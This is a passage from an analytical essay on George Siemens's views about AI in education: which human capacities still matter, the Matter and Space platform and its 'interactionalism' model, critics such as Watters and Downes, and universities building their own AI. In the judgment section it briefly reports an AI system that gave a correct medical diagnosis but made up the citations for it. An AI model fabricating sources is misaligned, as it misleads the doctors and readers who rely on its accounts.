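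He sounded more hopeful with Sarlin. If AI can do the work people do now, he said, they will do bigger, more complex and "quite possibly more human things" rather than sit and watch reality television. He was optimistic that people would make the right choice, though he worried about "large swaths of society" that AI was already harming.

Siemens told Sarlin that people will be willing to move up to higher-level work, but that doesn't resolve the worry he had raised with Allison, that AI would follow them there. He also predicted to Sarlin that within six to twelve months an agent would be doing much of what a person now does on a computer. If that is even roughly right, a student could enrol in a degree to learn the work one level above AI and find AI doing it before she graduates.

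Some people may never get the junior jobs in which they would develop expertise. Siemens told Allison that AI had hit entry-level programming jobs hardest, while senior engineers had become more important than ever. But those senior engineers learned to check code by writing it for years when they were junior. If culture passes on ways of thinking, as Heyes argues, a firm that stops hiring beginners saves money now but may have nobody to promote later. Siemens saw the problem and asked how universities could produce graduates who already have an expert's technical skills when they are hired, but he had no ready answer.

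Siemens has another response to AI's progress, which doesn't depend on people outperforming AI. He told Sarlin about a TEDx talk in which he suggested, in a way he now calls "quite naive", that AI might take over enough work to let people be more present with their families. Time with family is worth having even if a machine could entertain the children better, because its value doesn't come from AI's limits. Several items on his lists are also valuable for reasons unrelated to those limits.

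### Three claims about creativity, judgment and empathy

Siemens's lists mix three kinds of claim: that AI cannot do something, that people need an ability for their own lives even if AI has it too, and that people want certain things to come from another person. A new model can quickly disprove the first kind, but it has no bearing on the second, such as whether a child should learn to draw. What people want from one another can also change, though as much because of custom as technology.

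The claim that AI can't be creative already looked doubtful in 2022. Markauskaite and colleagues cited algorithms whose art people mistook for the work of classic artists as evidence that machines were moving into creative work. That is a weak test of creativity, because the style already existed. In her section of the paper, Rebecca Marrone set a harder test, defining creativity as the combination of novelty, effectiveness and sensitivity to context. She thought people were better attuned to context, which matters a great deal in a wedding speech, for example. She didn't expect AI to replace human creativity, but she did say that AI can be creative. The blanket statement of 2025 that nobody can automate creativity is hard to reconcile with her answer.

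Marrone also gave the best argument for why people still need creativity. A five-year-old who works out her own way to tie her shoes is being creative, even though millions of people can already tie theirs. The value lies in the discovery and what it does for her. It would be just as worthwhile for her if AI invented a better knot.

It is harder to tell whether people want creative work to come from other people. In 2023 SAIL linked to a report that the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld had stopped accepting submissions after receiving a large number of machine-written stories. The editors evidently didn't want these stories, but they may have objected to the number as much as to the machine authorship. Perhaps only a minority of readers would pay for a novel because a person wrote it.

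Siemens's best evidence that people still have better judgment than AI is that senior engineers have become more valuable because they check what AI produces. This shows that employers in one trade still rely on human judgment, but not that AI can't learn it. An item he shared in SAIL in 2023 illustrates why the checking mattered then. An AI system gave the right medical diagnosis but made up the citations for it, so a doctor who looked only at the diagnosis would have found nothing wrong. The example is more than three years old, though, and is weak evidence about current models.

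It may be more useful to distinguish work that someone can check easily from work that nobody can. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but there is no comparable test for whether a report has emphasised the right finding. Siemens drew a similar distinction when he told Sarlin that software has clear signs of success or failure and most knowledge work does not. If this distinction is the more useful one, creativity and judgment are poor categories for predicting what AI will learn next, since each includes some tasks with checkable answers and some without.

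Downes would see no reason in principle for people to keep an advantage in judgment. He holds that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally the same, which would make any gap a matter of degree. In his 2026 posts on the subject, he responds to other authors, not Siemens. Responding on downes.ca to a talk by Siemens, he found it "very similar" to what he wanted to say himself that week, but added that Siemens's questions about how and what to teach needed answers. The two men may be closer than the lists suggest, because Siemens wrote on elearnspace that neither knowing nor being is unique to humans. A machine that matched people at some task wouldn't prove Downes right, since machines and people could reach the same answer in different ways. But his view is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a permanent list of things AI can't do.

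People would still need judgment even if AI became good at it. A doctor who uses a machine's diagnosis has to decide whether it fits her patient, which is close to the skill Siemens described in 2022 as understanding the sources and possible errors of AI output. This takes knowledge as well as good character. Rory McGreal, a colleague of Siemens at Athabasca University, told McNeal that "You can't be an adaptive learner if you don't know anything". Siemens has moved towards McGreal's view, telling Sarlin that Google would not hire someone who knew nothing about Python or neural networks but was "a delight to work with". People may also want another person to make some decisions. Siemens told Allison that AI can assess students effectively with a clear rubric, but he wanted humans to keep making high-stakes decisions. Since he accepts that AI can grade, his position is better understood as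 a view about who should have authority over a student's future.

Whether empathy remains distinctly human depends partly on how it is defined. A system that detects distress in someone's voice and replies kindly already performs part of it. If empathy also requires feeling something, a machine would need to be conscious to have it. Siemens put consciousness on his 2023 list but admitted that he hadn't thought about it much. But a few months earlier, in SAIL, he was less interested in whether AI is sentient than in what it moves people to do, and observed that a book isn't sentient but can change a life. By that standard, a machine's reply succeeds if it comforts a grieving person, whether or not the machine feels anything. He can't easily keep that standard and also treat empathy as beyond machines.

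People still need empathy despite this objection, because someone who relies on a chatbot to word every apology still has to live with the people she apologises to. Evidence about what people want from one another is less clear. One study that Siemens quoted in SAIL found that people who used a chatbot more each day also tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. Lonely people may turn to chatbots more often, so the study doesn't show that machine sympathy is a poor substitute, and heavy use could even suggest that some people are content with it. Others want something that better wording can't supply. For example, a patient may want to hear bad news from a doctor who could fall ill herself one day, which gives a hospital a reason to keep the doctor in the room if it is willing to pay for her time.

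## Wellbeing, relationships and agency in an education built with AI

Health, friendship and a say over one's own life matter to people however capable AI becomes. Years before ChatGPT, Siemens was asking how educational technology affects all three, and from 2023 he helped build a platform that was supposed to support them.

### Five questions for a learning technology

In September 2015 the news site EdSurge republished a blog post in which Siemens broke with an industry he had worked alongside since the 1990s. In *Is Education Technology Losing Its Humanity?*, Siemens (2015) noted that people kept hearing how human machines were becoming, while educational technology "is making the human a technology". He had long worried about technification, and here he criticised two companies for it. Udacity sold short online courses aimed at jobs, and Knewton made adaptive learning software. Knewton's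 chief executive, Jose Ferreira, had boasted that his "robot tutor can essentially read your mind". Siemens wrote that such products have students sit and click while the software makes the decisions, which leaves no room for exploring tangents or for the confusion that comes before understanding.

He offered five questions for judging a technology:

1. Does it encourage creativity and self-expression?
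2. Does it help the learner to develop as a person?
3. Is it fun and engaging?
4. Are the human teacher, fellow learners or both at the centre?
5. Does it take the whole learner into account?

In the same post, Siemens praised his own project with Intel, which was building a model of the learner from social and contextual factors as well as cognitive ones. But he objected to software that uses information about students to make decisions for them. In 2020 he warned in EDUCAUSE Review that personalised learning tools would make people more willing to be "nudged and shaped" to suit algorithms. In SAIL's *Dehumanizing, Robots Breaking Fingers, Mozilla* (2022), he asked what it would mean for a classroom agent to mimic emotions to push students towards success.

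### The three domains of Matter and Space

Siemens told Allison that Matter and Space organised its work around three domains. The first is the knowledge and skills that make a student employable, which most universities concentrate on. The second is human skills, including communicating, working with others and pursuing a goal over time. Students mostly pick these up by accident. The third is wellbeing, which covers physical, mental and emotional health and the question of what a good life is.

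The founders expected AI to help most in the first domain, by helping people keep up as jobs change. In the second, it could make it somewhat easier to learn to deal with other people and point out things a student had missed. They expected it to help least with wellbeing. A wearable device can show that someone slept badly, but Siemens thought wellness would "always require deeply human anchoring".

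Siemens calls wellbeing the most neglected domain because universities rarely treat it as part of learning. He thinks it may also be the most stable, since skills may become outdated quickly but people will still need sleep, decent food, community and close relationships. But that doesn't show that a university is the right place to meet those needs. For example, if a student sleeps badly because she works nights, a different job may help her more than a module on rest.

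His measure of success also gives wellbeing less weight than one might expect. He told Sarlin that the real test of a programme comes five years after it ends, when a university should ask whether graduates earn more, have been promoted or have seen their lives transformed. The first two of these concern work. If wellbeing is as central as he says, the university should also ask whether graduates are healthy and have people they can rely on.

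### Interactionalism

Siemens developed a teaching model for this kind of education with Tanya Gamby, David Kil, Rachel Koblic, Paul LeBlanc and Mihnea Moldoveanu. They called it interactionalism in their 2025 article for EDUCAUSE Review, which begins with their criticisms of current teaching. They describe three channels between teacher and student, each narrower than the last. The "downlink" carries lectures and readings to everyone in the same form. The "uplink" carries back a few quizzes and assignments. The third channel is feedback on that work, which usually comes too late to help. A student who gets her essay back after three weeks with the comment "develop your argument" has already started the next one.

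Interactionalism has three pillars. In dialogical learning, students hold two-way conversations with AI agents instead of attending lectures, and get continuous feedback. In interactive skill building, they practise questioning, judgment and adapting ideas to a context, also in conversation with AI. The third pillar, "meta-human skills", covers thinking about one's own thinking, managing one's emotions, and designing and improving AI agents. Students also negotiate their goals and materials with the instructor.

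AI would handle explanations, so teachers would spend less time delivering content and more time mentoring and leading discussion. They could use the classroom for debates and shared problems, with laptops closed. They would assess how students work as well as what they hand in. If a student wrote with AI, the teacher would look at how the student prompted it, checked its claims and improved the result.

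According to the article, a probing ten-minute conversation reveals more than any other form of assessment. For a class of 300, those conversations would take a teacher fifty hours, so few teachers hold them, but AI agents could. Assessing students this way is one of the article's best ideas, because a student who has only memorised an answer tends to run out of things to say after the second follow-up question. But a student working at home could have another AI system listen in and suggest replies. The article also proposes counting students' questions towards assessment as much as their answers. A student who knows her questions are being assessed may keep the most basic ones to herself, even though they are often the ones she most needs to ask.

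Downes found the framework reasonable overall, and thought its terminology blended connectivism with research on people and autonomous machines working in teams. But he asked why it had to happen in a university, when society as a whole could offer it without barriers to entry. Siemens had raised a similar question in his talk *The Space for Humanity in the Age of AI*, asking what role colleges have once chatbots can teach and support students. *From Personalized to Precision Learning*, a later EDUCAUSE Review article by the six authors, gives a partial answer, though it doesn't mention Downes. It argues that people can trust universities with personal data more than they can trust companies, and that universities can build communities. Greater trust is a reason to keep student records away from technology companies, but a public library could hold them too, so it doesn't explain why someone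 should have to enrol.

### The platform and the five questions

At the launch, Downes (2025) described the platform as a question-and-answer chatbot called Learning Environment 1, or "Elly". The article on precision learning sets out a larger plan, in which the university would combine its scattered records into a profile of each student's knowledge, circumstances and even psychological makeup. A language model would then use the profile to generate lessons as the student needs them, which the authors call "computed curriculum". They admit that no institution has yet built such a complete profile.

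They illustrate the plan with three students. June, who left education decades ago and wants to work in healthcare administration, gets examples from that field and extra help with digital skills. Marcus sits down to study at ten at night after several days of poor sleep, and the AI offers him a light review instead of the demanding exercise he was due to do. Kaya is racing through a session on data visualisation, so the AI challenges her to make a scatter plot from data about her garden.

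By the standards of 2015, the design does well on creativity, at least for Kaya, and very well on attention to the whole learner. It would notice that Marcus is exhausted, which few universities would do. Only students can say whether it is fun. Its effect on their development is less certain. Its makers warn that if a student reads slowly, the system might keep giving her shorter texts, which would spare her frustration but deprive her of the practice she needs.

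The design does worst on the question about teachers and peers. In the three examples, June, Marcus and Kaya learn with the software, and no teacher or classmate appears. The first pillar of interactionalism is also a conversation with AI agents. On a campus, students might use the time this saves to meet with their laptops closed. But most SNHU students study online, many while holding a job, and their class ends when they close their laptops. They would need regular group calls or something similar, and neither article explains how the platform would arrange them.

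The makers see part of this problem. They ask what twenty students on twenty different paths would still have in common, and worry about adding to loneliness. Yet they also write that an AI system which knows a student's profile can create a "synthetic relationship" that feels authentic, and they compare the profile to a great teacher's understanding of their students. They report that people who talk about such teachers say those teachers made them feel they mattered. Making a student feel that way takes more than information, since the student may want to matter to someone who could have given their attention to somebody else.

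### Watters's criticism and the missing results

Watters criticised Matter and Space soon after it unveiled its website, when the company had two expensive-looking videos but no product. In one of them, Siemens said the company aimed to know its learners better than any institution ever had. Watters thought this ambition was about a century old. In the 1920s, Ben Wood of Columbia University wanted to gather and record comprehensive information about students, and Sidney Pressey promised that machines would pass on knowledge so that teachers could care for people. She also quoted Ferreira's claim that Knewton could tell a student that she learned maths best between 8:40 and 9:13 in the morning. Ferreira's "robot tutor" had provoked Siemens's farewell to educational technology, so Watters asked what had changed in ten years. She did not think "the technology" was a satisfactory answer.

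The other video was a short science fiction film in which a Lakota boy on the Pine Ridge reservation receives smart glasses with an AI "copilot". Watters pointed out that about 60 per cent of homes there have no electricity, water or sewage system. She objected that the film leaves out the reservation's history and shows no elders or teachers, apart from some blurred figures at the start.

An old promise can still come true, and language models can do things that Pressey's machines could not. The film was also an advertisement, so it is weak evidence of how the platform works. But her point about absent teachers also applies to June, Marcus and Kaya, and the software that judges when Marcus should study hard is close to what Ferreira was selling. The precision learning article doesn't mention Watters, but it acknowledges that companies such as Knewton had mixed results. Its answer to worries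 about data is "radical transparency", meaning that learners know what the system collects and why. Marcus could then find out that the software tracks his sleep, but he might not be able to refuse the tracking and still get the same education.

Results from students could settle some of this. In SAIL's *Building AI University, Anxiety, Mixed results?, AI Use* (2025), Siemens announced a first deployment with about eight universities, and he later told Allison that the pilots had been "promising". He said the focus was now on deployment within SNHU, including how far students trust the tool. In 2022 he had complained in SAIL that education was "still largely buying on hype". Neither he nor SNHU appears to have published the pilots' results, so buyers of his own platform still seem to lack better evidence.

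*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of a study assistant that the University of Maryland built. Only 15 per cent of students in the trial used it, and the university is still holding off on a wider release. SNHU could run a similar trial. The makers argue that a curriculum that changes for each student needs new kinds of assessment, but they also promise that all twenty students will master the same skills. If so, those students could attempt the same final task as a group taking an ordinary course. SNHU could also ask both groups how lonely they feel before and after the course.

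### More time for one another

Siemens's largest hope for relationships concerns life outside the classroom. In *The art of being human in the age of AI*, Scapin (2024) shared his TEDx talk about what AI means for connection, community and identity. Siemens still hopes that AI will let people be more present with their families. He told Allison that AI could return people to their humanity, much as mechanised farming spared many people hard physical labour.

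The comparison is less encouraging than he intends. In the same answer he said that work had been dehumanising for 200 years, which is roughly how long it has been mechanised. Mechanisation reduced one kind of toil but also turned workers into what he calls "machine extensions". AI could easily have a similarly mixed effect.

The hope also conflicts with cognitive escalation, in which people use the time AI saves to take on bigger work. Suppose an administrator saves five hours a week on reports. She can use them to go home early on Friday or to start another project, but not both, and her employer will probably have a preference. The SNHU leaders he trained seem to have taken on more work, since he told Sarlin about their "more substantive work" and didn't mention anyone going home earlier. The outcome depends on who controls the hours that AI saves, so better software won't settle it.

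In a survey published in November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital asked more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries about their relationships and use of AI. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that about 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, a third had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though the researchers cautioned that this link does not show causation.

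The survey gives Siemens's fourth question more weight, though it doesn't test his hope, which is mostly about working adults and their time. According to Gault, young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. Some respondents had none of the kinds of friendship the study examined. They stood out for lacking a trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers allowed for country, age and relationships with parents. This is also a correlation, but teachers are among the few such adults most young people meet regularly. A school that used AI to reduce contact with teachers would be taking a risk with the students who have the fewest other people to turn to.

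Money and safety matter too. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), a local news report on what appears to be the same survey, says wellbeing was more strongly linked to home safety, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. Matt Crosslin, who writes the blog EduGeek Journal, made a similar point when he criticised AI and Siemens in December 2025. He wrote that we already know what works in education, and listed "time, funding, nutrition, safety for all". Downes dismissed this as an empty comment. The list is thin as a plan, but the survey suggests that Crosslin was right to focus on basic needs, which a platform can't meet just by noticing that Marcus is tired.

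### Universities as builders

Siemens also wants universities to have more agency. He told Allison that they have almost no influence over how companies develop AI, although their budgets would give them a great deal if they acted together. Without a plan of their own, they hand over control of their data and rent systems that don't reflect their values. Downes quoted the remedy Siemens proposed on his blog: "We need to build AI products the way that we now build courses."

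Siemens seems to think universities should build the agents and workflows around a language model. He doesn't seem to be asking them to train a leading model, which few could do. He wrote in SAIL that universities could swap one company's model for another without losing much quality, and that building was getting easier for people with technical talent. A university that built its own agents and workflows could change suppliers and decide where its student records go, but it would still have little say in how the model behaves.

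He thinks every university should build, especially those whose students come from groups that higher education has underserved, because commercial developers often treat these students as an afterthought. But these universities often have the least money to spare and may not be able to fund a venture as SNHU did. Siemens told Allison and Sarlin that universities face other obstacles too. The sector has no shared idea of what it wants from AI. Many of its leaders have barely used the technology, so they can't govern it well, and he called traditional leaders "grotesquely uncurious" about its consequences. Many universities also lack the technical staff, so he expects start-ups to change them fastest. He was more forgiving of universities' slowness, because a large mistake could affect students' lives for years.

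Part of his response is bringing institutions together. He told Sarlin about the Chief AI Officer Network, which gathered leaders from elite research universities, community colleges and others in Boston. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google presented their plans for education there. The network's members want to influence those products, learn from one another and press for rules that put learners ahead of the AI companies. SNHU also started the Institute for Practical AI with Stanford, Michigan, Minnesota, Georgetown and Adelaide to check whether AI tools do what universities expect.

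Siemens told Allison that students should have an active voice in these decisions and that this "cannot be a top-down process". But he didn't mention any students when he described the two groups to Sarlin, and the network is designed as a meeting of senior leaders. Interactionalism gives students a say in their goals and reading, but that is different from a say in what the system records about them. SNHU could start by letting students vote on whether the platform may use their sleep data.
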